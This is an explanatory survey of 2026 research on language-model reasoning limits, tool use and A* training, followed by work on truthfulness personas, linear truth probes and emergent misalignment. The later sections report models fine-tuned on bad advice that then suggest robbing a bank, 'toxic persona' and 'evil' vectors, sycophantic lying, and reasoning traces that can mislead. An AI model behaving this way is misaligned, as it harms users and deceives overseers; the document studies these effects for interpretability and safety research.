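Models released in 2026 still fail on long searches. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models descriptions of real scientific papers and their references, and asked whether a chain of citations linked one paper to another. The papers were too recent for the models to have seen in training. When the chain had 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Four of the eight models never got the right number when asked to count all the papers linked to a given one. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Tran and Saparov infer that the models often stop searching too early.

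Results on logic problems are similar, with one exception. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six models at depths from 4 to 32, and all of them got worse as depth increased. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on these problems by reinforcement learning, scored 40 percent at depth 28. Of the six larger models, which had no such training, only Qwen3.5-397B matched it. The exception comes from *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which tested whether models could decide if two things are equivalent given a list of other equivalences. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made errors less than 1 percent of the time, while the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on more than 90 percent of the largest problems. A long chain of inferences therefore does not by itself make a reasoning model fail.

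Size still helps reasoning models, but with diminishing returns. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on simple tasks such as adding long lists of numbers. Doubling the number of parameters let a model add lists about 1.6 times as long.

Letting models run code made a much larger difference. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to work out the next piece of a hidden logical formula from the pieces already found and some new data. Depth is the number of pieces already found, all of which the model has to take into account.

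| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code at depth 255 were server errors. In a test on two smaller models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in the conversation but no longer let the models run it, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The models could describe the right computation but couldn't carry it out themselves at that length. The task isn't graph search, but a short program can also search a listed graph easily.

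### Teaching a model to use A\*

Another approach is to train the model on a good search procedure. A\* ("A-star") is an algorithm from 1968 that finds shortest paths. It keeps a list of places it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

$$f=w+h,$$

where $w$ is the cost of getting there and $h$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate must never be too high, or A\* may miss the shortest path. If $h$ is always zero, the method becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores without any sense of where the goal is. In the Alice example, a perfect estimate would show that "Alice has fur" can't lead to the goal, so A\* would never explore beyond it.

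Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, turned the steps of the A\* search algorithm into English and trained small Llama models to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct proofs, and in some versions efficient ones. On ProofWriter, the collection on which Saparov and Mitchell had tested their symbolic system, the best 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 0 to 93.5 percent, counting only proofs in which every step relied on was correct. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.6 percent with worked examples in its prompt but no special training. In 2022, showing a model examples of depth-first search had made almost no difference, so training on search seems to help more than prompting with examples of it.

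The gains were smaller on DeepRD problems, even though these had lookaheads of only 5 to 10. In the imitation stage, models trained on A\* with a perfect estimate of the distance to the goal did poorly on these problems, while those trained on Dijkstra's algorithm solved more but took many unnecessary steps. The poor A\* result makes sense, because a model that imitates A\* has to judge for itself how far each statement is from the goal, which it can't do well without lookahead.

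### Do these limits rule out automated research?

Rameshkumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models are unlikely to succeed at automated research if they can't generalize to more complex problems. In 2026, AI systems proved major open theorems. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds with no outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, November 2026). The proof has a computer-checkable version. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

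The prediction was therefore wrong, either because newer systems generalize much further or because research doesn't require this kind of generalization. The first explanation has some support, since curriculum training greatly extends lookahead and reasoning models go further than ordinary ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both 2026 models, still collapsed without tools. None of these studies tested the unreleased models that produced some of the mathematical results, and those models may search much better than the public ones.

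The second explanation has stronger support. A research system can run programs, which was enough to prevent the collapse in Koplow and colleagues' experiment. It can also make many attempts. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find its own Navier–Stokes proof, for the case with an outside force. If one agent chooses a wrong step, another may not, and a proof checker can reject mistakes. Once a system has proved an intermediate result, it can start the next search from there, so no single search has to find the whole proof.

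Mathematical problems also contain clues that DeepRD deliberately removes. Someone who knows the field can often tell which approach is promising, but nothing about the word "zorbi" suggests where a rule will lead. Rameshkumar and colleagues used the number of lines in a proof as a rough equivalent of lookahead. The median proof in their collection had 16 lines, which is about the lookahead at which models began to fail on DeepRD's English problems. If the two measures were truly equivalent, half of those ordinary proofs would be long enough for models to start failing, and the theorems of 2026 would be far too hard for the models.

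Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easy to check and may not need a long proof. It is still unclear how much of the success came from better models and how much from tools, checkers and repeated attempts. Running the models behind these proofs on DeepRD, with and without code, would help to separate the two.

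## How does this work bear on truthfulness and AI safety?

Valid reasoning can still lead to false conclusions if it starts from false premises, and language models learn from text that contains many false statements, none of them labeled. By 2023, researchers had found that they could often tell from the numbers inside a model whether a statement was true. This was surprising because a model trained on such text might be expected to repeat whichever claim is most common, true or not. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, by Joshi, Rando, Saparov and two others (2023), proposed an explanation.

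"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" defines truthful text as text that agrees with facts most experts in the field accept. It defines untruthful text as plausible misinformation that appears in the training data, such as conspiracy theories about vaccines, and excludes errors that a model makes up itself.

### The persona hypothesis

Text on the internet comes from many sources, and a model can predict it better by working out what kind of source it comes from. An article that reads like BBC news will probably continue with claims the BBC would make. No source is right about everything, but reliable sources may resemble one another, for instance in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. Joshi and colleagues call the common origin of such a cluster a persona. In their account, a persona $\lambda$ shapes the beliefs and style $\theta$ of each source, and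 the source then produces a text $x$:

$$\theta \sim p(\theta\mid\lambda),\qquad x\sim p(x\mid\theta).$$

They propose that a model infers from the context whether the text comes from a truthful or an untruthful persona, represents this internally and continues the text to match. They add that this is possible only if the truthful sources in the training data share features. They tested the first claim on an existing model, Alpaca, and the second on small models whose training data they controlled.

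### What Alpaca's internal numbers reveal

A linear probe is a very simple classifier. It takes the list of numbers $h$ that a network holds at one position and layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold:

$$w\cdot h+b>0.$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights on labeled examples and test the probe on new ones. A probe this simple can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already present in an accessible form.

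Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had another model, GPT-judge, mark each answer as truthful or not. The probes used only the numbers that Alpaca computed while reading the question, before it wrote any answer. The best probe scored about 65 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. This was better than guessing, and the score rose when the probe was given more of the question. The probe also beat guessing within five of the six largest topic categories, so it was not just detecting topics that Alpaca handles badly. The signal must therefore have come from the question itself, perhaps from its style or a false assumption in it.

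Next they fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further) on true answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help with a question about climate. They also trained separate copies on false answers and on two general question-answering datasets.

| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA, GPT-judge (%) | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human graders (%) | Truthful on BIG-bench misconceptions, human graders (%) |
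|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on true answers made it more truthful, even on whole categories of questions left out of the training. General practice at answering questions did not help. A quarter of the training data worked about as well as all of it. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly switches the model to a truthful persona it already has.

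The gain on TruthfulQA may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to reject assumptions. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the questions contain false assumptions, so "no" is often the right answer. They used the BIG-bench misconceptions as a check, but with only 83 questions the margins of error were about 10 points either way. The rise from 54.2 to 59.4 percent could easily be chance, while the fall to 30.7 percent after training on false answers is too large for that. So the evidence that the effect carries over to another dataset is much better for training on false answers than for training on true ones.

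### Arithmetic with unreliable sources

Joshi and colleagues tested the second claim by inventing arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, then the true answer to op(3, 2) is 5 and the false answer is 1. Every line of training text named a source and gave one equation. Truthful sources used the true meaning of each operator with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and untruthful sources with a probability between 0 and 0.2. In the comparison data, each source was right about different operators, and none was reliable overall. The true meanings still appeared, but no group of sources used them consistently.

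Four-layer transformers were trained on these lines, and probes were then used to predict whether a model's next answer would be true. The probes were more accurate when the training data contained a group of truthful sources. Without such a group, their results varied widely.

In another test, the data showed some sources using only three of four operators, and the models had to predict those sources' answers on the fourth. When the data had a truthful persona, the models predicted mostly true answers for sources that were right about the first three operators and mostly false answers for sources that were wrong about them. Without such a persona, the predictions showed no clear pattern. The models even favored false answers for the most truthful source, because the source it most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator.

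The models also seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. Probes could recover the true answer at least 91 percent of the time and the false answer at least 79 percent of the time, whichever kind of source the line named. Control probes for an unrelated operator stayed below 48 percent. If large models work the same way, a little fine-tuning could change a model's behavior a lot, because it only has to change which answer the model picks.

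The toy data differs greatly from real training data. Each line of toy text names its source, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer it. In the toy data, both meanings are also equally easy to compute, and the truthful sources agree on nearly everything. Joshi and colleagues don't know which features group truthful sources together in real models. If the grouping depends mostly on formal style, a model would treat a well-written falsehood as true.

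### Truth without labels or style

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed both the source labels and the differences in style. Each of their training sequences contains two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise the program picks both answers at random. The first fact is therefore a clue to the second. With very many possible answers, a model that uses this clue lowers its average prediction error by

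$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. At $\rho=0.99$ that is only about 0.08 bits, but a one-layer transformer still learned to use it. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 a linear probe could separate true from false sequences.

This answers part of the objection about superficial features, since a model can learn to track truth from which statements appear together. It is less certain that real text has the necessary pattern. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two "false" event mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so the result is weak evidence about writers who get facts wrong. In their more relevant test of Llama 3 8B, the correct completion of a factual statement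 was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones.

A single truthful persona that controls answers on every topic now looks doubtful. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked on the other four kinds but almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did work, so the network does have a general truth direction, where a direction is a pattern of change in its numbers. But when the researchers pushed the model along that direction, its answers got slightly worse, whereas pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The general direction may therefore represent truth without controlling what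 the model writes.

The meaning of a truth direction can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed role-play dialogues to Google's Gemma 3, including one about whether the model is conscious. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the model came to represent false answers as factual and true answers as non-factual, while its representations of basic science facts changed little. This fits the idea that a model infers a role from context. It also makes a fixed probe less reliable as a lie detector.

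Openly assigned roles seem to have less effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. On a scale where 0 is the model's typical score for a false statement and 1 is its typical score for a true one, scores for false beliefs from the character's era rose by only 0.05, although the model stated them readily. Framing may explain the difference from the Gemma result, because Lampinen and colleagues also saw much weaker changes when the text was clearly a science-fiction story.

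### Personas and harmful behavior

Later researchers usually use "persona" to mean a character or trait that a model can take on, rather than a cluster of sources. Much of their work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about topics such as car maintenance. The model then suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

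Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into many features. One feature that became more active after training also responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such characters in pretraining (its initial training on large amounts of text), and that training on bad advice amplifies these characters because they make such advice more likely.

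That is close to what Joshi and colleagues proposed for training on false answers, with much stronger evidence that the internal feature causes the behavior. But truthfulness and good behavior don't always change together. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Emergent misalignment can also affect how a model represents truth. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, it moved false claims about historical atrocities up by 0.28 on the same scale.

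Anthropic has done similar work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers find a vector by prompting a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use this and other evidence to argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this explains.

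Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3, an open model, after only 0.22 percent of its pretraining (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). Vectors from early pretraining still changed the behavior of the finished chat model. However, truthfulness was not among the four traits they studied.

Tracing bad behavior to particular texts has been harder. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the training examples therefore matters as well as their subject. Joshi and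 colleagues also fine-tuned on questions and answers, so their results don't show what would happen if a model were simply trained on more false web pages.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) cite the persona hypothesis as a basis for their method of detecting deception and sycophancy. They found the main directions that separate honest characters from deceptive ones, or flatterers from critics, and then trained probes on those directions alone. These probes usually worked better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar datasets. They tested two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

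### A research agenda for safety

Saparov has also worked on AI safety more broadly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions, most of them roughly the size of a doctoral thesis. Saparov is the second of 42 authors and one of 14 whom the author notes credit with a "major contribution". The notes don't show who wrote which part, so the paper's claims are not necessarily Saparov's own.

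| Group | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7 | Reasoning, effects of scale, risks from AI agents |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | Fine-tuning, evaluation, security against jailbreaks |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | Choice of values, misuse, governance |

Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. Assurance means evidence of either. They compare language models to bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which engineers could hardly certify without understanding the physics. Testing alone may not be enough for language models, because they can develop behaviors that the tests did not cover. Benchmarks also can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it as intended. On TruthfulQA, for example,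 a false answer from Alpaca may mean that the model didn't compute a true answer, or that it computed both and gave the false one.

Reasoning is one of the seven challenges in scientific understanding. Anwar and colleagues say researchers don't know enough about how reasoning emerges, or how it changes with scale, to predict confidently what future models can do. They ask whether scaling improves reasoning, what mechanisms produce it, which aspects of training lead to it, how well models handle non-deductive reasoning, and what transformers can't compute. Saparov's later experiments on search and on Occam's razor address several of these questions.

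Such predictions would help developers estimate a model's risks in advance and design suitable safeguards. The failed 2025 prediction about automated research shows that reliable predictions are still far off. It underestimated what AI systems would soon do, and that kind of error could leave developers unprepared for a dangerous ability.

Anwar and colleagues also cite Saparov's PrOntoQA-OOD study in the agenda's discussion of in-context learning (learning a task from the prompt alone), for two findings that existing theories don't fully explain. Models can learn from a prompt to reason about unfamiliar kinds of problems, and they sometimes do worse when the examples in the prompt resemble the test questions more closely. If nobody understands how prompts change a model's behavior, it is hard to rule out that some prompt will bring out a dangerous ability or get around a safeguard. Anwar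 and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can be misleading, so reading it may not solve this problem.

### What Saparov has said about risk

On the Purdue project page, Saparov argues that understanding the reasoning of current models is particularly important because organizations increasingly use them in college admissions, hiring, student evaluation, banking and software engineering. Saparov also attributes some hallucinations to overgeneralization, in which a model draws too broad a rule from the cases it has seen. One of Saparov's aims is to build systems that can check whether their own reasoning steps are sound.

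In the summary of the November 2025 talk, Saparov writes that knowing whether the limits on reasoning are fundamental will help people "better understand the risks posed by future LLMs" as investment continues. Saparov does not say which risks, and recommends no policy there or on the project page. The 2024 agenda discusses governance, but it has 42 authors, so it is a poor guide to Saparov's own views on regulation.
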